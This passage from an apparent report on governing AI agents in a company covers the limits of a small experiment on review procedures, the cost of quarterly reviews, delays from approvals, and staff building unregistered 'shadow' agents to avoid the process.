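These samples are too small for firm conclusions. The 95% intervals for Opus 4.8's improvement in prior authorisation run from 12% to 43% without the procedure and from 23% to 59% with it. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory, and the advantage of the single sentence could easily be due to chance.

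The experiment also left out most of what a quarterly review does. It tested eight of the full framework's 26 components completely and four partly. It didn't test human approval or an evidence log. At most, the results support preferring a few specific checks to a long general policy, and retesting those checks when the model changes.

A company could collect better evidence from its own departments by randomly choosing half of them to begin reviews in January and the rest in July. An audit team would measure both groups in the same way throughout, recording how long expansions lasted, what mistakes cost and how many unregistered agents turned up. The auditors would have to report dangerous expansions immediately in both groups, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. With only ten or twelve departments, the result would be uncertain, but it would be about the company's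 own agents.

### What a review costs

Suppose the review takes six hours for each of the company's 42 most dangerous agents and one hour for each of the other 168. That is 420 hours a quarter, or €25,200 at €60 an hour. If the review reduced the expected €75,000 loss from everyday mistakes by 10%, it would save only €7,500. To cover the remaining €17,700, it would have to lower the chance of a €2.4 million loss by about 0.7 percentage points a quarter. The case for a review therefore depends mainly on rare, severe losses, which are the hardest to measure.

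The company can reduce the paperwork by having software compare the simple agents with their baselines, so people review only the differences. It can also collect each fact only once, because if owners have to enter the same permissions in the register, the renewal form and the quarterly report, the three versions will soon differ.

Delay is harder to see in the accounts. If an upgrade would save 167 hours of approvals a quarter, each week of delay loses about 13 of them. The company can limit this by deciding on upgrades throughout the quarter whenever the running total leaves room. On a related point, FedScoop reports that the FDIC suggests in a request for information that banks may need flexibility to test new technology before they fully integrate it. The agency also asks how examiners can tell a controlled experiment from careless adoption.

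Staff may also avoid the process. Gartner analyst Shiva Varma told IT-Online that excessive restrictions on simple agents slow down work and lead to "shadow development", in which people build agents without permission. This is an analyst's opinion, but an employee who waits six weeks for permission to use an agent that summarises documents has an obvious reason to run it under her own login instead. If she does, the agent adds nothing to V, so a stricter process can make the portfolio profile look better while supervision gets worse.

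A company can make it easier to register an agent than to hide one by approving read-only agents within a day and not punishing people who report agents they have already built. It should also record how long each decision takes, and check whether newly discovered agents resemble requests that it refused or left waiting. If many do, staff are probably building agents in secret because of the approval process.
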